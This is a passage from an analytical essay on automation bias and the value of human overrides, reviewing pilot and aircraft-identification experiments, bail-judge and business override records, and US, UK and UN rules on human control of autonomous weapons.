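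In the experiment, making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve their checking of the automation. Pilots who already felt accountable checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply tend to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a commander could get the same result by ordering people to take responsibility.

### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

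People may make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and trust the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 70 students a written scenario in which nobody could overlook the evidence. In it, the pilot of a twin-engined aircraft hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing.

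Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and on average showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably obeyed wrong directives because they hadn't checked the gauges.

Following the more reliable source is sensible, but pilots who do so will still often be wrong. Suppose the gauges are right 90% of the time and the computer 80%, their errors are independent, and exactly one engine is failing, with each engine equally likely to be the one. The chance that the gauges are right and the computer wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree, the gauges are therefore right about 69% of the time (0.18 ÷ 0.26), and nearly a third of the pilots who override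 the computer will shut down the wrong engine.

It is also much easier to weigh evidence in a written scenario with percentages and no deadline than in a cockpit. Later laboratory work suggests that some people do look at a contradictory reading but then discount it or fail to take it in.

If the main problem is that people fail to look, though, a telephone call has an advantage over a gauge because it interrupts whatever the person is doing. A call from air traffic control might reach an officer who would never have checked a second screen. The interruption still has to be specific, since Captain Rogers of the Vincennes heard the words "possible COMAIR" and fired anyway.

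Another remedy is to put the contrary evidence where the officer is already looking. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on team training and new displays. One experimental display listed the evidence for and against a track's suspected identity and plotted the track's altitude over time, so a climb would appear as a rising line. This could have helped the Vincennes's crew see that the airliner was climbing, but it could not have shown them the pilots' radio calls, which the ship never received.

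### Remedies tested on students

Skitka tested simpler remedies on another 144 students. For half of them, the word "Verify" was added to every directive from the aid. Some flew alone and others in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid and another that they must. A third group also had to check and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

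| Remedy | Effect on obeying wrong directives | Effect on missing unannounced events |
|---|---|---|
| A "Verify" prompt with each directive | None found | None found |
| An instruction that checking is compulsory | None found | None found |
| A second crew member | None found | None found |
| Training about the two errors | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 | None found |

Most surprisingly, adding a second crew member did not help, even though two people should have had twice as many chances to notice a problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that teams and individuals were equally prone to both errors. The copilot also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment did not test two people who were only watching, but soldiers in a control van have other work too. An armed force should not assume that a second approver halves the risk.

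The "Verify" prompt may have failed because it appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so operators could not use it to tell which ones to check. Tesla faced a related problem with drivers who stopped watching the road. In December 2023 it recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that drivers could easily ignore the instructions that came with the update, and that its effect was still unclear. The paper recommends qualification standards for users, based on case studies rather than a trial.

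Training about the errors was the only remedy that reduced missed overrides, but the trained students still obeyed 43% of the wrong directives. We also can't tell whether the training made their decisions better overall, because the experiment's outcome measures did not include refusals of correct directives. Suppose there were 88 correct prompts for every six wrong directives, as in the first experiment. The training would prevent 1.25 errors, and the students would lose that gain if they refused 1.25 more of the correct prompts (1.4%).

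People become less willing to follow a machine that raises false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes student pilots who flew while an alerting system monitored the airspace for other aircraft. As the system gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and flew better. Ignoring alerts freed their attention for flying, but a pilot who habitually ignores alerts will eventually ignore a true one. A remedy that only makes a weapon crew more suspicious could likewise lead them to ignore true alerts.

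No remedy in these experiments increased correct overrides without also increasing wrong ones. The written engine scenario comes closest, because students who knew how reliable the computer and the gauges were followed whichever was more reliable. But the students made their choices on paper, and a battery crew rarely has a trustworthy figure for the reliability of either its software or the person on the telephone.

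### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Most early experiments on automation bias used civil flying tasks, although the engineer Mary Cummings studied it in software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test with a military theme on 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

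Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. A random draw determined whether the advice was right.

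Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because changing an answer is an error only if the first answer was right. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have got 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. Sensible people would also rely less on the advice if they were better at the task, and participants who got every practice aircraft right did change their answers less often after AI advice than those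 who got none right (18% against more than 25%).

Still, knowledge of AI seems to have helped some people use the advice well. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of accurate decisions about whether to switch rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But the highest levels of knowledge are hard to study in this sample, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

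### West Point cadets

The newest test is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

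The cadets' training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect. The cadets volunteered, and the public sample had done the task three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77% correctly in practice against 52% for the public sample. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of that difference, but a score based on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill.

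Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This would suggest that wrong overrides were far more common than missed ones, but the figure is doubtful because the reported number of trials seems too high. Kahn and colleagues count 516 trials for the cadets and describe them as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, so they would have received advice about 519 times in total. If the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted them in only about half of the rounds with advice.

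The 516 trials therefore probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard that the AI agreed and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45% figure would be little evidence about wrong overrides. The count of people misled by the AI is sounder, because there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the wrong one must have started with the right one.

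The paper's main historical example of people wrongly rejecting a machine is also doubtful, because the paper says Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner, which Aegis could not do.

Cadets took the adviser's testing into account. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This gives some support to telling operators how reliable a system is. But in the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. An armed force that overstated its testing could mislead the officers who pay attention to testing.

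### How far the results apply to weapons

Nobody was in danger in these experiments. The cadets completed a survey for a small course bonus, and the students flew a simulator. People might check more carefully when lives are at stake, but they might also have less time and attention to do so. The experiment with the false engine fire is the best evidence that expertise does not remove the problem, though those pilots also knew they were in a simulator.

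The machines were also wrong far more often than an armed force would accept. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time. Rarer failures would give operators fewer chances to make these errors, but could make operators more likely to err when a failure occurs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people relied too heavily on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A Patriot operator who has never seen a false missile track might therefore do worse than Skitka's students when one appears.

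In the simulator, obeying a wrong directive also required pressing a button. Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone intervenes, so an operator who is distracted or undecided lets it fire without agreeing with it. The aircraft experiments could not test this kind of failure, because participants always gave their own answer first and then chose whether to change it. Answering first may also protect people from the machine's influence, since an operator who sees a hostile label before thinking about the track has no earlier judgment to defend.

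In both aircraft experiments, the researchers prepared the recommendations in advance instead of using a working AI model, and participants saw no reasons for them. A language model could also give reasons, and an officer with contrary evidence would then have to judge those reasons as well as the recommendation.

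## Records of overrides in courts, hiring and business

Counts of correct and wrong overrides in military operations would be better evidence than experiments, but no armed force publishes them. Courts and companies have much larger records of professionals overruling a computer, often because they thought they had information it lacked.

### The outcome nobody sees

To tell whether an override helped, we need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant until trial, and the judge jails him instead. He can't miss his court date or commit a burglary while in jail, so nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for the people the judge selected for release. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject.

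If a judge is good at spotting danger, looking only at released defendants makes the algorithm seem safer than it is, because the judge has jailed the worst of the people the algorithm would have freed.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They first assumed that none of the jailed defendants would have caused trouble, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

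They worked around the missing outcomes by using the court's rota. Defendants went before whichever judge was on shift, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar defendants on average. Some judges were much more lenient than others. A few released nearly all the defendants whose risk scores were low enough for the algorithm to recommend release, so almost no outcomes were missing for those defendants.

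The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They fitted a straight line to the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated that 13.8% of the group would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released them all. Repeating this for other cut-off scores let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in being stricter would do equally well in this comparison.

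### Nine judges in ten

The records cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with the algorithm's risk scores and recommendation. The report also contained information the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charges and warnings from court staff. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

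The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so it is fair to score them on that alone. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and on average the judges' discretion raised the rate of these outcomes among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random, although the uncertainty is wide, from roughly 40% to 97%.

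Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% got into trouble, but Angelova and colleagues estimated that only 14.7% would have if the judges had released everybody. This implies a rate of about 9% for the people in jail, so the judges were jailing people who were, on average, safer than the ones they released. The 9% is uncertain, because a one-point error in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about six points. The main result is more reliable. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made assumptions favorable to the other judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm.

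### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the better results were not just luck.

To see what set these judges apart, the researchers split all 62 into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They put a judge in the low-skill group only if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm, so the high-skill group could include judges who were probably worse. Even so, the high-skill group reduced trouble by an average of 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5.

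The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way. The researchers then trained a program to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from how they used information the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

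Low-skill judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which predicted little, and to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat to others, which was a better predictor. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking events. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes also had a recent disaster in mind, the attack on the Stark. His case is harder to judge because an attack on one ship in the Gulf is some evidence of danger to the next ship, whereas one defendant's crime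 is almost no evidence about another's.

Experience, politics and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, treats the explanation for the better judges' performance as only suggestive because the sample of 62 judges is small.

Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects a judge from blame if the release goes badly. An officer might likewise expect less blame for a mistake made by obeying a weapon's software than for one made by overruling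 it.

A more encouraging example comes from a child-maltreatment hotline, where a software glitch showed call workers wrong risk scores for some families. Chouldechova (2022) and co-authors found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, so their overrides tracked its errors to some extent.

### Managers and merchants

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest scoring group but could still hire whomever they liked (US National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). Introducing the test raised new workers' average time in the job by about 15%.

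The researchers could not observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. This comparison is weaker than the one between bail judges, because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. Length of stay is also only one sign of a good hire.

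A company can avoid much of the selective-labels problem by running an experiment in which the computer's choice sometimes stands. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could overrule a tool's stocking decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining ones.

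A likely reason is that a newer product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge matters more. This fits the earlier suggestion that a weapon crew's judgment is most useful in conditions the software was not designed for.

### Sales forecasts

Forecasting largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because eventual sales show how wrong both the software and the person were. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. Staff adjusted the software's forecasts very often, changing 91% of them at one food manufacturer.

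At the three companies that were not retailers, these changes reduced the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 points. Large changes helped most, while small ones made little difference or slightly increased the error. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because large changes require courage, so people make them only when they have reliable information.

The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. Lowering a forecast usually helped, but more than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. If the companies had banned increases and kept the reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points. The likely cause of the mistaken increases is optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. In a missile battery, fear could similarly make crews readier to believe that a track is hostile than that it is friendly.

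When the retailer's staff raised sales forecasts, they more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would almost never run out, which is naturally a higher number than the most likely sales. Similarly, an air-defence crew might hold fire on a probably hostile track because a wrong shot would do far more harm than a wrong hold. That crew could look incompetent to someone who counts only right and wrong identifications.

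Newer work is less favourable to the forecasters. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only slightly more than half of products. They found weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. The forecasters seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or not very informative cues.

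### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

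The average hides two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
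| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. Giving people explanations or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

An operator who looks at the same radar data as a more accurate classifier is probably like the people judging hotel reviews. A call from air traffic control could help that operator judge one track better than the classifier, but the hotel and bird experiments did not test this, because the people and the AI judged the same material. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, so it would now outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person to such tasks tended to make the results worse.

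Average accuracy also leaves out the size of the mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that listed a textbook for $23 million and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny. Almost anyone could have caught those errors, but a false track that looks like an ordinary missile is much harder to catch.

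### Giving private information the right weight

In experiments reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. This may explain why people so often misuse what they know.

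Suppose an operator always averages the software's estimate with their own, and the software rates each of two tracks 95% likely to be hostile. The operator has no extra information about the first track, only a vague feeling that it is 55% likely to be hostile, and so settles on 75% when the estimate should have stayed near 95%. A reliable call identifies the second track as an airliner, and the operator's own estimate, taking everything into account, is 5%. Averaging raises that to 50%, when it should have stayed at 5%. The operator gives the software too little weight on the first track and far too much on the second.

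One remedy is to ask people a narrower question. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, 2021) compared asking people for their own forecast with asking only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacked. Asking for the adjustment produced more accurate predictions, because people are inconsistent when they rework data the algorithm has already used. An officer applying this would ask the operator what had come in by radio, rather than whether the track looked hostile.

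Radiologists make a related mistake. A study by Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information and overlooked how far the two overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both.

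Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the gain from AI help depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows, and there is a loss if the person combines the two badly, for example by treating overlapping evidence as independent. An operator who counts a silent transponder twice makes this mistake.

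### How far the civilian records apply to war

The average bail judge in the study had about 610 cases and made about 110 overrides, but the estimates for individual judges were generally still too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably. A Patriot officer may face one doubtful missile track in a career, so an armed force could not identify its own skilled minority from combat records. Choosing the most senior officers might not work either, since experience did not predict skill among the judges. Simulators could give each officer hundreds of tracks, but the value of the results would depend on how realistic the simulated radio calls and rumours were.

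In one respect, overrides are easier to assess in air defence than in court. Investigators can often identify an aircraft whether or not the crew fired on it, but a court can't learn whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. A command could therefore log each veto with its reason and check later whether the aircraft was an airliner. This wouldn't work for a phantom track, because there is no aircraft to identify, or for many people on a target list, because an army may never learn whether a man it spared was a militant.

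Companies can also run experiments on overrides. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price most products while managers, who are on the loop, watch and can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments to measure the effect of the managers' interventions. An armed force could not do this with live missiles, because it would have to fire some of the shots that its operators had vetoed.

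Feedback does not guarantee learning, though. Forecasters had sales figures to learn from but still raised forecasts they should have lowered. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies effectively recorded the reasons for adjustments, so it was probably hard to tell good reasons from bad ones.

Civilian professionals also had far more time than a weapon crew. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the pharmaceutical company in the forecasting study spent about 80 person-hours a month on review meetings. If these professionals misused private information, a crew with one minute will probably do no better with the same kind of information. But a crew's best cues can be much simpler. Knowing that a scheduled flight is at a certain position takes less judgment to interpret than knowing that a defendant has a mental illness, which may or may not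 affect his chance of returning to court. The civilian results are therefore strong evidence against overrides based on hunches and vague reports, but weaker evidence against those based on a definite identification.

The comparison is less favourable to weapon crews because an enemy may deliberately feed them false information. For example, an enemy pilot who knows that a battery trusts calls from air traffic control has a strong reason to fake one. An over-optimistic sales department is about the closest parallel in these records.

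The harm from mistakes also differs between courts and war. When Angelova and colleagues weighted the defendants' offences by their harm to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. With a weapon, the gap in harm between wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire can be much wider. By the earlier scoring calculation, saving one airliner might justify many wrong decisions to hold fire.

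However, no ratio of harms can justify overriding at random. If the machine's recommendations to fire are right 98% of the time, random vetoes will stop 49 correct shots for every wrong one. That is worthwhile only if a wrong shot is more than 49 times as harmful as wrongly holding fire, and in that case the crew should never fire on the machine's recommendation alone.

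## Whether to require an override or give the machine the missing information

An armed force can use information its weapon lacks in two ways. It can guarantee that a person is able to stop the weapon, as most proposed laws try to do. Or it can connect the weapon to the information, such as a flight plan or a radio call, so that the software takes it into account.

### American rules on human judgment

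The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Pentagon's summary, designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot, and a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon in a suitable place may already have exercised all the judgment it requires.

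The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to be supervised.

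So the operator of a supervised weapon has the means to act, which is the last of the four conditions for a useful override. Whether that operator receives a cue depends on what commanders arrange.

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for controllable AI, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed, but an operator able to do this could still not know that the target was an airliner.

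Targeting doctrine is also moving away from approval of each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April revision of the doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements could both be true, since the doctrine is describing future systems.

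The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 is more specific than the directive. Liang reports that it would require weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, monitoring data for the controllers and records of how the system selected its targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate text may not make it into the final law. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would also write design and safety requirements into law.

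The committee also wants a register of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could supply some of the evidence on overrides that armed forces do not publish, but it might omit cases where an operator wrongly stopped an attack on a valid target, because these involve no system failure. The register would then include overrides that saved an airliner but not those that spared a hostile aircraft, unless the Pentagon chose to log both.

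None of this clearly covers software that recommends a target but does not fire, as in the Minab case. The House text would require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

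### A five-second minimum

ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. Commanders could waive the delay when necessary for a mission, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI cites research, some of it on drivers of automated cars, as evidence that people need at least about three seconds to form a useful picture of a situation and gain less and less from extra time after about seven.

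Most of the crews in the earlier incidents had more than five seconds. Captain Rogers had nearly four minutes, the crew that shot down the Tornado probably had about one, and the Tor operator near Tehran had 43 seconds. The rule might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18, because with a few more seconds someone could have opened the screen showing the track's speed. But the exemption would probably cover defensive systems like Patriot.

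The research also measures how long people need to understand what is in front of them. Asking another unit a question takes longer, perhaps 30 seconds on a good line. In that time, a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres, about half the range of a Tor, and a ballistic missile arriving at 1,500 metres a second covers 45 kilometres. There is therefore time for a telephone call against some threats but not others, and no single legal minimum delay will suit both.

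| | Does the cue reach the person? | Is there time? | Can the person judge it against the machine? | Can the person act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Left to commanders | No fixed minimum | Relies on training and "appropriate" judgment | Yes, for supervised weapons |
| Senate committee's text | Only the machine's own monitoring data | No fixed minimum | Records help investigators afterwards | Yes |
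| ARI's proposal | Not covered | Five seconds, with exemptions | Makers would disclose known failure modes | Yes, unless waived or exempt |

ARI accepts that time is not enough and also calls for training and better displays. But the first column is the weak one, and most of the earlier cases went wrong there. A rule to address this might forbid a battery to fire on its own judgment unless it has a working line to air traffic control and the day's flight plans. By its own account, Iran had roughly this kind of rule, and the operator fired anyway when his message didn't get through.

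### The talks in Geneva

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

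The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. It adds that the convention works by consensus.

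The weapons under discussion select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty limited to them would not have covered most of the disasters described so far, because a person chose to fire at Iran Air Flight 655, at Flight PS752 and at the Gettysburg's own jets, and a person approved the strike on Minab. The Red Cross also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Such a ban could prevent some machine errors, but it would not help a supervisor catch the rest.

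### Weapons that lose their link

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports. In June, officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

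Al Carns, the armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might make it necessary to remove the human, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Another defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that human involvement must be provided for, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The official wording is loose enough to allow both positions. An officer who chooses the area and the type of target, then lets the weapon find one, is arguably involved in a way that suits the context.

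Jamming is a better argument for relaxing the override requirement than the enemy's morals. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot. How much human control is lost depends on the drone. If the pilot has already picked out a vehicle and the software only holds the course, the pilot could use what they knew until the link failed. If the drone searches for a target by itself, as TecnoAndroid says the Ukrainian Saker Scout can, enemy jamming determines whether anyone who learns something about that target can override the attack.

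ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, and also the case in which the human fail-safe is missing. The earlier rule for when to fire helps here. If a drone wrongly holds off, its owner usually loses the drone and the chance to hit one enemy target, whereas a missile battery that wrongly holds fire may lose its base. Suppose letting an enemy vehicle go leads to 0.2 deaths on average, and a wrong attack kills three civilians. The drone should attack only if the chance that the target is military is above about 94% (3 ÷ 3.2). Over a trench line with no civilians for miles, a wrong attack does much less harm, so the threshold is much lower. The commander therefore has to know before takeoff which kind of place the drone is heading for.

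These errors may already be happening. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, the first documented case of its kind in that war. In May a Ukrainian drone hit an oil site in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid mentions Russian interference with the drone's autonomous systems as a possible explanation, but this is conjecture.

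### Control in name only

A human supervisor with a working link to the machine may still add nothing. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that this had already happened in air defence. According to ARI's summary, decades of automation have gradually made it normal for operators to approve the machine's output, so human control exists in doctrine but hardly in practice. For control to be meaningful, operators would have to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around the target and be able to question the result.

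Rubber-stamping describes the Patriot crews of 2003 well, but not the Vincennes crew, who contradicted what Aegis had recorded. As far as the public accounts show, the Tor's operator and the Gettysburg's captain also made their own identifications. The people in these last three cases needed better information, which a rule against rubber-stamping would not have given them.

Accidents are also a poor sample for judging whether human control works. Some Patriot crews in 2003 doubted the software and held fire, and nobody has counted how often that happens. But Bode and Watts's argument doesn't require every operator to be passive. If lawmakers assume that a veto works when it usually doesn't, they may accept a worse machine. An analyst interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly worried that the Senate bill might preserve only the appearance of human control unless Congress added ways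 to hold people accountable.

### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, the engineer who studied automation bias in missile software, proposes a different response to the same weakness. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that governments should rely less on an operator catching errors in the last seconds and more on certification, meaning tests before use that show the weapon can do its task reliably. ARI cites her earlier work, which argued against high levels of automation in risky settings because no decision aid is perfectly reliable. The two positions are compatible if most systems would fail certification.

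Certification works well for errors that repeat. If Army testers could have refused to certify Patriot before 2003, their finding that it misclassified some tracks would have had more influence.

Rare errors are much harder to test for. To be 95% confident that software mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without an error. They can run that many in a simulator, but the result applies to the war only if the simulated flights resemble the real ones, which is harder to ensure than for TCAS. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition, trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until its makers added pictures from there.

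Testing also requires people to do it. The Senate bill would give the job to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A weak certificate could be as useless as a weak veto, and more dangerous if it persuades an armed force to drop the veto.

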